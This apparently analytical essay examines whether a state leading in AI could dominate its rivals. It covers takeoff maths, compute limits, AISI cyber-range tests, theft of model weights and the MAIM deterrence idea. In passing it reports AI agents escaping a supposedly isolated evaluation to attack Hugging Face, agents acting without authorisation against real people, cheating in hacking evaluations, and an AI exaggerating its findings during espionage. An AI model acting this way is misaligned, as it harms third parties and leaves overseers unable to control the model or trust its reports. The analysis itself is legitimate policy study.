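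In the continuous model, growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote occurs only in a narrow range of cases. When Ord models improvement in discrete steps, this kind of growth becomes the normal result whenever the percentage gain per generation keeps increasing and the time per generation can't approach zero.

It seems very unlikely that rounds of AI self-improvement can keep getting shorter indefinitely. Some rounds take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the program that feeds it its tasks, but these improve only a small part of the system, and the gains soon run out. A better way to train models takes months to show results, and the next generation of chipmaking machines takes decades. If each round has a minimum length and improves the system by a constant percentage, growth accelerates while AI takes over the work, then continues at a fast but steady percentage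 rate, and finally levels off.

If each round of self-improvement took a month and doubled the efficiency of AI software, the software would be about 4,000 times as efficient after a year. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous. But the first doubling would still take a month. A takeoff within a day would require either many complete rounds in that day or a very large jump in a single round.

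### A year of progress in an hour

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not taken from any of these papers, shows how far growth would have to go before a year's worth of progress fitted into an hour. Suppose that AI does all the research from today, that AI software is now becoming three times as efficient each year, and that p is 1.2. Setting A to 1 at the start makes k the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The time to the asymptote is

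1 / ((p − 1) · k) = 1 / (0.2 × 1.1) ≈ 4.5 years

The pace of progress, measured as a percentage growth rate, is k·A^(p−1). A year has 8,760 hours, so the pace must rise 8,760-fold. A^0.2 must therefore equal 8,760, and A must equal 8,760 multiplied by itself five times over, or about 5×10^19. The results for three values of p are:

| p | Time to the asymptote | Growth in efficiency needed for a tenfold pace | Growth in efficiency needed for a year's progress in an hour |
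|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.5 years | 100,000-fold | 5×10^19-fold |
| 1.39 | 2.3 years | about 370-fold | 1.3×10^10-fold |
| 2 | 11 months | 10-fold | 8,760-fold |

The equation can produce a few hours of enormous progress, but only after a period of slower acceleration. When p is 1.2, for example, the pace takes four and a half years to reach a year of progress per hour, and the asymptote comes four and a half hours later.

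A 5×10^19-fold improvement in software efficiency is also physically unrealistic. The largest training runs today use more than 10^26 operations. With that improvement, a run of 10^26 operations would need only about two million, far too few to write down every learned value in a large model. Efficiency would hit a limit long before that.

An 8,760-fold improvement isn't absurd. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. But p can be 2 only if λ exceeds β by 1. If λ can't exceed 1, this requires that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress, and that ideas never get harder to find. Nothing in the history of research suggests that these conditions hold.

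A defender of the fast view could answer that smarter AI systems might contribute far more than a count of them would capture. As Chan and colleagues point out, a million mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one genius has, so growing intelligence could raise the effective workforce much faster than A does. This is a reasonable objection to the equation, and nobody has good data on it. Even if it is right, training runs and experiments would still take as long.

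### Compute for experiments

Researchers test most of their ideas about AI by training models, which takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to the final training runs for its products. Adding 20 million AI systems as researchers wouldn't add any compute for their experiments.

How much limited computing power would slow AI self-improvement depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this by fitting two versions of an economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The result depends on whether useful experiments must get bigger as the largest training runs do. If they must, the limited data suggest that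 better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues think it is an open question whether experiments must grow, because small ones may reveal little about very large models, but researchers can already predict some results from small tests and may learn to predict more.

More efficient software reduces the computing power a given experiment needs, but it also lets a company train a more powerful model on the same machines. Experiments may have to grow with the model, so more efficient software doesn't automatically solve the problem of limited computing power.

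Ho and Whitfill show that limited compute could greatly lower their own estimates. If research effort depends two-thirds on compute and one-third on labour, and compute is fixed, the relevant figure is only a third of r. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to between 0.4 and 0.63, well below the threshold for accelerating progress. Chan and colleagues' calculation of a tenfold pace does not include this adjustment.

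If labour and compute are even harder to substitute for each other, progress has an upper speed limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a standard formula in which a number, ρ, describes how easily one can replace the other. With ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, fitting a year's progress into 12 days. The limit is very sensitive to ρ, whose true value is unknown. If labour and compute have equal weight, a ρ of −0.5 allows only a fourfold speed-up. Making a year's progress in an hour would require a ρ of about −0.08, which is close to the two-thirds, one-third case, where there is no upper limit.

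Historical data may also overstate what r would be if the supply of compute stopped growing. Algorithms improved while developers were rapidly adding compute, and some of the gains appear only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives a large advantage in big training runs but a small one in small runs. Without more compute, some of these gains might stop. Cunningham and colleagues also give a more hopeful explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large machines because they expected to have them, and they might find others if they had to.

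Compute will grow rather than stay fixed. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI systems bring in revenue that pays for more chips. At that rate, the stock would grow about sixfold over the year and a half in Chan and colleagues' calculation, but this growth would help very little during a takeoff of a few days.

### Data, stubborn tasks and training time

Data could run short as well. Much of AI's progress has depended on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply will grow too slowly to support even the current pace. Developers increasingly train models on problems with checkable answers, where a model learns from its own successful attempts. This works well for mathematics and programming. It may also work for much AI research, because an AI system can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved.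 Feedback in biology is slower and more expensive, and by Reed's argument about practice, the same is probably true of many other kinds of work.

Some parts of AI research may take longer to automate than others. The slowest step then limits overall progress, as in Thorstad's argument. If AI made half of the computation in a training run 1,000 times as efficient but couldn't improve the rest, overall efficiency wouldn't quite double. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the unimproved part limits it. Some improvements can also yield only small gains. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting the program could at most double its speed.

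Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remain difficult to automate. But they know of no data showing which tasks those will be or how much they will slow everything else down.

Training time is the most direct obstacle to a takeoff within hours. A leading model can take three months or more to train. At that rate a company can complete only about four full generations a year, however clever its researchers are.

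The company could use better software to shorten the run. If software became 100 times as efficient, a 90-day run would take about 22 hours, but the new model would be no more capable than the old one. To get a more capable model, the company has to use some of the improvement for a larger or more thorough training run, which takes longer. It could also keep improving a finished model with additional training, as developers already do, without starting again. Chan and colleagues don't know how much either method can achieve.

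So the objections apply most strongly to the fastest version of the claim. Fixed compute could prevent an acceleration or only slow it down, and the evidence doesn't show which. A minimum time for training and experiments would still allow years of progress within months, but not within hours unless the AI systems could improve without new training runs.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI already improves itself enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or machines. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests.

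An efficiency gain of about 15% raises a model's score by one point, and historical data suggest that 15% more research effort eventually produces a gain of about that size. So if a model that scores one point higher also makes research 15% more productive, the loop of self-improvement sustains itself. If the increase in productivity is smaller, each round produces a smaller gain than the last.

One estimate of how much each point has added to productivity so far compares two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI assistants had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compared with the 15% needed for the loop. Reaching 15% per point over the same period would have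 required about a ninefold gain.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. In a separate survey, technical workers estimated the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain works out to only about 4% per point. Making engineers faster also doesn't speed up research by the same amount, since research needs compute too.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software becomes three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. With the tenfold estimate and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%. The fourfold productivity gain would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold gain would not. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the researchers describe the calibration as "very loose". They say they are least certain about how much a more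 capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain from the newest models may be larger. Several figures from the companies point that way:

- The share of Anthropic's approved code that AI systems wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.
- The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.
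- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that went to running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.
- When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in a research project, its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's models of 2025.

These figures show that AI does much more of the work than it did a year earlier, but not that AI research has sped up by a similar amount. A company can write eight times as much code and still have to wait for the same machines to finish its experiments. AI systems also remain weak at some important tasks. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

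They still think that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by the middle of 2028, based on the recent trend in the length of tasks it can complete. Forecasters were more cautious in August 2025. Experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more machines) would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%.

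Better measurements wouldn't necessarily give much warning of an explosion. Ord notes that whether growth approaches an asymptote depends on the whole future course of the curve, so measuring feedback today can't confirm or rule out an explosion, though strong feedback is evidence for one. He wants companies to report their generation times, particularly for training new models. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems. There are no public figures for spending on running AI systems.

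If an acceleration begins, Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to be narrow at first. AI would improve fastest at work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming, mathematics and making AI software more efficient, and more slowly at most other jobs. A state could then have AI systems far better than any human at writing and analysing software long before it had a superintelligence.

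## Could the leading state break into its rivals' secrets and defences?

Hacking is mostly software work, where AI is improving fastest, so researchers can partly test the third step of the chain on existing models. But near-total access requires much more than skilled hacking, because the leading state would have to enter almost every system its rival depends on and find what matters in them before the rival could respond. In the fastest version of the claim, all of this happens within hours.

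### "Not in weeks but in hours"

The closest thing to direct evidence for that version is a remark by Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. He told a Senate hearing on June 11, 2026 that Anthropic's model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), he attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the military's Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most secret networks. Taken literally, the remark means that a model well short of superintelligence has already done to the United States much of what, according to the claim, a superintelligence would do to a rival.

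The remark is second-hand, and Rudd did not testify at the hearing. The Senate Banking Committee's page for the open session, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses: a lawyer for a technology trade association and three people from policy institutes. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, so he had a reason to choose a striking example.

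The Economist printed the remark three days later, in an article about a new American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's latest models. Social media users then claimed that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* wrongly placed the remark at a hearing of the Intelligence Committee, which would have made it sound more like an official finding.

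On June 23 an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a weaker account. Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together under Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find flaws in important software. The official said the model identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

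Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, also warned against reading the quote literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he called printing the quote without caveats a mistake, Straight Arrow reports.

Almost nothing else is public. In *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim*, a self-published blog post from the same month, The CyberSec Guru found no incident report, technical bulletin or independent confirmation of which systems were involved. It is not publicly known whether the testers gave the model passwords or a starting point inside the networks, how much people helped it, or whether anyone was trying to stop it. "Broke into" is also unclear, since it could mean anything from reaching a login page that should have been hidden to reading every file. Rudd had led the NSA for only three months and came from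 special operations, so he may not have chosen his words as a computer specialist would.

The NSA also has an advantage over a foreign attacker when it tests its own networks, because its staff can bring the model inside. Governments normally keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so a Chinese system with the same skills would still need a way to reach them.

Warner's remark and the official's account both suggest serious weaknesses in American classified systems, but neither is good evidence that a foreign state could exploit them from outside.

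### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published much more detailed evidence. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones to measure partial progress. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

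In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. Harder tests followed:

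| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that fully succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 in AISI's first report, 3 of 10 in a later one |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
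| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is an easy target because it has no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

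AISI meant Zero Energy to be much harder. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate sections for the office, management and research, and stronger security throughout. AISI planted no route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two models had solved it.

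Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. Both models found their own way in by forming hypotheses and running experiments, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

So measurements now support the claim that a break-in could take only hours, at least for one small network. The price also matters for a state that wants to attack many targets at once, since a thousand such attacks at $168 each would cost $168,000.

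Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. The network's machines had automatic protection, but nobody monitored or responded to alarms. A setup error gave the models better initial access than AISI had intended, and AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The test was harder in other ways, because the network lacked the careless users and old equipment found in real ones. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

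AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the public versions of these models from carrying out attacks. Those safeguards make ordinary criminals less of a worry, but a leading state could disable them on its own models.

### How fast hacking ability is growing

AISI also measures hacking ability much as METR measures software ability, by the length of task that the best models can complete, in this case 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

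The test no longer has enough hard tasks to measure the latest models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what the models can do. In July 2026 AISI found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, so some successes may be due more to shortcuts than to the skill being tested.

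These problems make the exact rate uncertain, but not the direction. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that AISI said in December it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow. But the trend measures the length of task a model can complete, not how many guarded networks it could enter or how long it could stay there unnoticed.

### An attack on a real company

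In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI was running a hacking evaluation with about 1,200 agents that it believed were isolated. From July 11 to 13, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

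This intrusion was on a scale that AISI's simulations don't measure, and its target was a live system, not one set up as a test. It is weaker evidence about whether agents could steal a state's secrets, because Hugging Face runs a public service that anyone on the internet can reach, while a defence ministry can keep its most important networks offline. The agents also failed to stay hidden. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, within a week of its start, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

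METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how OpenAI's evaluation scored them. AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own evaluations had also acted without authorisation, taking sustained action against real people and organisations. A government planning an attack would need agents that kept to the targets it had chosen. If it released thousands of them against a rival, one that strayed could attack an ally or alert the rival to the whole operation.

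### From entry to near-total access

An attacker who breaches one government network may still have to break into others to reach classified files. In November 2026 intruders breached an unclassified intelligence system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the disruption had not affected classified systems.

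**Isolated networks.** AISI says its simulated attacks begin after the attacker has reached the network. To reach a network that is physically separate from the internet, an attacker first needs a person or a piece of equipment to cross the gap. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, even though the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. But Stuxnet's makers had prepared for years, and Iran went on enriching uranium. An AI system might plan such an operation in seconds but then have to wait weeks for someone with access to enter the site.

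Some of what the leading state would most like to know isn't stored on any computer. It may be in an engineer's head, as Davidson said of the know-how at companies like ASML, or it may be a decision that a rival's leaders have not yet made. A superintelligence could infer a good deal from people's messages, purchases and movements, but it would still be guessing. A rival that feared this surveillance could also move more of its planning to paper and private conversation.

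After breaking in, the leading state would still have to find what matters in the data it stole. In 2025 hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to spy on about 30 companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025). It often exaggerated what it had found, claimed to have login details that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to sift data much faster than analysts, who now take days or weeks, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). Better AI would probably reduce this obstacle to total access more than any other. But a rival can plant false documents, and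 even a very intelligent reader may be unable to tell a good forgery from a real document without other evidence.

**Moving the data.** A petabyte is 10^15 bytes, or 8 × 10^15 bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits (10^10 bits) a second, copying it takes

8 × 10^15 / 10^10 = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 days

Copying one petabyte of data in an hour would take more than 220 connections of 10 gigabits per second, all running at full capacity, and the victim's staff would probably notice. An attacker who used only 1% of one connection to avoid attention would need about two and a half years. A large government probably holds far more than one petabyte.

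Reading it would be slow too. A petabyte of plain text is roughly 250 trillion tokens. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, processing a petabyte would take 25 days, although models process text faster than they generate it.

An attacker can avoid most of this by copying selectively. A terabyte, a thousandth as much, takes 13 minutes to copy and can hold hundreds of millions of pages of plain text. The leader's AI could also search the files on the rival's own machines and send back only what looked useful. Either way, the attacker has to know what to look for and search without being noticed.

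Near-total access would require the leading state to enter many systems, and it could be discovered in any of them. If it entered 100 separate networks, each with an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that all 100 intrusions would stay secret is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. With a 1% chance of discovery, it is about 37%. Finding one intruder does not reveal the others, but a government that found one in its foreign ministry would start looking in its defence ministry, and might disconnect both.

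Anthropic's own monitoring eventually caught the 2025 campaign. A state running its own model would not have an American company monitoring its use, so it would have a better chance of avoiding detection. It could also move so fast that its rivals discovered the attack too late, but then it would have little time to be careful. Moving faster usually means sending more data and probing more systems at once, both of which make an attack easier to spot.

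### A few critical systems might be enough

Defenders of the claim can answer that the leader doesn't need every secret. It might only need to shut down its rival's AI data centres, military communications and power supply for long enough to complete its own takeoff or win a war. For this kind of sabotage, the attacker doesn't have to copy archives, or stay hidden once the sabotage begins. Attacks on nuclear command systems raise further questions about deterrence.

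The test results fit this version better than they fit total access. In Zero Energy, the models only had to take control of the research section, and they did so without learning everything else about the company. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on a site with industrial equipment. The first version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was not evidence that the industrial part was hard.

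AI-assisted attacks have disrupted real governments too. RFJ reports recent ones against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after one such attack.

The leading state could also break into its rivals' networks long before its takeoff began. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. A superintelligence given this kind of access by its government's spies might do in hours what would otherwise take months.

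This is the strongest form of the third step, but it has drawbacks. A government usually gives its most critical systems its best protection, spare equipment and most alert staff. It can also disconnect them from the public internet. A rival's AI data centre, for example, needs electricity and cooling to continue training a model, but not the public internet. The leader would also have to know which systems were critical and what backups existed, and finding this out requires much of the access that a narrow attack was supposed to avoid needing.

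The attack would also have to work the first time. Practising on copies of a rival's software would help, but a state can't rehearse against a whole military network without risking discovery. If half the network survived, the rival would know it was under attack and still be able to respond.

Disruption also has to last. An outage of several days could decide a battle, or give the leader a few more days of secrecy during a very fast takeoff, but it would not stop a large country from rebuilding its AI programme over the following year. For lasting dominance, the leader would need to keep attacking while the rival repaired its systems and learned from each attack, or use the outage to gain some other advantage.

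### Attack and defence as AI improves

Rivals would have AI systems too, so the leader's prospects depend partly on whether better AI helps attackers more than defenders. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled land invasions and attacks on software in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). In each model, extra effort on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

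A simplified example shows why this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. The attacker finds a share a of them, while the defender finds and repairs a share d. If the two searches are independent, the average number of flaws that the attacker can use is

100 × a × (1 − d)

When both sides search equally well, the results are:

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
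|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 |

At first, better searching for flaws gives the attacker more ways in, because the defender still misses most flaws. Later, the defender finds nearly all of them, leaving few for the attacker to exploit.

The same formula shows how much a lead in AI would help an attacker. If the leader finds every flaw and its rival finds and fixes 90%, the leader has ten ways in. If the rival finds and fixes 99.9%, even a perfect attacker has only about a one-in-ten chance of finding a way in. A rival could therefore be well behind the leader in AI and still be safe from this kind of attack, provided its own systems could find and fix nearly all the flaws.

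But the example assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find. The ones that remain after a thorough search may be those that the defender's AI can't recognise at all, and a superintelligence would have its greatest advantage in finding these. AISI built Zero Energy with help from an American security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design, yet the models found routes that the builders had not planted. The example also leaves out people who give away their passwords and staff who set up equipment badly. Nobody has good data on how many flaws a large government's systems contain, or what share a given model would find, so it isn't clear where states now are on this curve.

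### Finding flaws and repairing them in time

Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own source code, which an attacker may have to steal, and they can test software before anyone uses it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and other organisations with early access to Mythos found thousands of critical flaws within weeks, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. The CyberSec Guru cites a report that the NSA was using Mythos Preview by April 2026 to look for flaws in its own systems. The tests behind Warner's remark may therefore have made American secrets safer.

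Defenders without the very best model can also do much of this work. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to the US government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reports. AISI found that two Chinese models which anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A rival state could use models like these now to search its own systems for flaws. In a takeoff lasting days, though, a model several months old might be too outdated to help.

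After finding a flaw, defenders have to write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything else and install it on every affected machine, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. Some old machines can't be repaired. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take equipment offline if they can't maintain or monitor it. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Many organisations still need to hear it, which suggests that repairs often lag behind discoveries.

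Takeoff speed affects defence as well as attack. If AI improves over months or years, a rival state can use each new model to find flaws that the last one missed, and it has time to repair them before the next model arrives. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence overnight, the rival has to rely on the repairs it has already made, the networks it has already isolated and its ability to shut down its other networks quickly.

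The leader can slow its rivals' repairs by keeping its best models to itself, but this can also hurt its allies and its own companies. The American directive of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models, and Anthropic responded by disabling the models for every customer. According to Straight Arrow, the directive also barred AISI, which belongs to a close ally, from using Mythos. The experts who wrote to the government warned that taking away the best defensive tools was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing. The leader also has to defend itself, since a rival only a few months behind could use similar skills to steal its model weights.

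## Would the leading state keep its lead?

Even a system that could break into every rival network would give a state an advantage only until others had something similar. Rivals could copy the leader's methods, steal the system, or attack the data centres that run it. The leading state could also lose control of the system, or the company that built it could have more say over it than the government.

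### Copying

Public estimates put China months behind the United States. In spring 2025, Wildeford and Delaney judged in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the gap was only about six months. In AISI's later hacking tests, two Chinese models that anyone can download lagged by four to seven months.

The real gap may be smaller, because Chinese developers could have better models that they haven't released. The gap in research may be larger, because a company that trains its model on a better model's answers can match many of the better model's test scores without learning how to build the next one.

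AI companies' leads over each other are short too. Anthropic led AISI's hacking tests in April 2026, but OpenAI soon caught up. Both companies are American, so this didn't help China, but it suggests that keeping methods secret rarely protects a lead for long.

A four-month lead could still become a very large gap in software efficiency if AI research sped up. Suppose both countries make their AI software three times as efficient each year. A leader four months ahead then has software about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. Now suppose the leader automates its research and progresses ten times as fast from then on. The rival reaches the same point four months later and speeds up just as much. By then the leader has made 40 months of progress at the old pace, so its software is 39 times as efficient as the rival's, even though the rival is still only four months behind.

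| Pace after automation | Leader's advantage if the rival is four months behind | Leader's advantage if the rival is one month behind |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.4-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 times as fast | 3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 10 times as fast | 39-fold | 2.5-fold |

The last column shows how much copying would help a rival. If the rival cut its lag from four months to one, the leader would be 2.5 times ahead instead of 39 times. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether a rival could do this in the middle of an acceleration. The example also assumes that the leader speeds up overnight. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress takes about 17 months to become ten times as fast, which would give the rival longer to study the leader's work.

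### Stealing

A thief who takes the model weights gets a working system without training it, and can run it, remove its safeguards and train it further. Stolen research methods are harder to use, because the thief has to understand and implement them, but they can also help the thief build the next system.

Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) agrees that keeping a superpower out is implausible, though Eric Schmidt also thinks a rival only months behind could never catch up. A single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. According to the paper, more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Keeping a superpower out would mean removing them, which would send talent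 abroad, and moving the remaining researchers to an isolated site. The paper advises protecting model weights only well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees.

A state that stole the weights would still need computers to run them. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times, roughly equivalent to a million people. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only 1,000 copies. In the growth equation Ord uses, the speed of progress depends on compute raised to the power λ. If λ is 1, the thief's research would move a tenth as fast as the leader's, and if λ is 0.5, about a third as fast. In either case, the thief would catch up on the day of the theft and then fall behind again.

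Stolen weights also go out of date. If the leader's AI improves ten times as fast as AI does today, a month-old copy is behind by ten months of progress at today's pace. The thief would have to keep stealing, and risk discovery each time.

But a rival doesn't need to overtake the leader to avoid domination. It could use even a few copies of a stolen model to search its own military software for flaws, and finding nearly all of them might be enough to keep the leader out.

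Rivals' shortage of chips also depends partly on the leader's export policy. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

Preventing theft might expose the leading state to the worse threat of attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe this dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*: rivals keep pace if they can steal the work, but have more reason to attack if they can't. Extreme security would also tend to concentrate the project in one place, where a single strike could destroy more of it.

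### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would attack, or at least threaten to, and that the threat could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which any nuclear attack would bring devastating nuclear retaliation.

According to this argument, a state that tries to build superintelligence first endangers every other state if it loses control of the result, and has them at its mercy if it keeps control. The others therefore have a reason to stop the project before it finishes. They also have the means, because the project depends on large data centres that outsiders can disrupt. The leading state can foresee this, so it has little reason to try. This works without a treaty, but only if every side understands the situation.

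Rivals could move up a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

1. They spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. They secretly steal weights, tamper with training data, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints its makers.
3. They openly use cyberattacks to shut down data centres, their cooling systems or the power plants that supply them.
4. They bomb the data centres or power plants.
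5. They threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The second rung is attractive because training often goes wrong anyway. Engineers whose model turned out worse than expected might blame bad luck.

The leader could try to put its data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. A state that is only months ahead can't easily spend years on construction. The underground data centres would also be hard to cool and even harder to expand. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach them, and rivals could attack while they were being built.

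They accept that governments would have to maintain the standoff, partly by making clear which projects they would attack and how. Governments should also build data centres far from cities and let others inspect them, perhaps with AI systems that report only whether a site follows the rules. They should agree not to fortify their sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The standoff is meant to give governments time to reach an agreement, not to last for decades.

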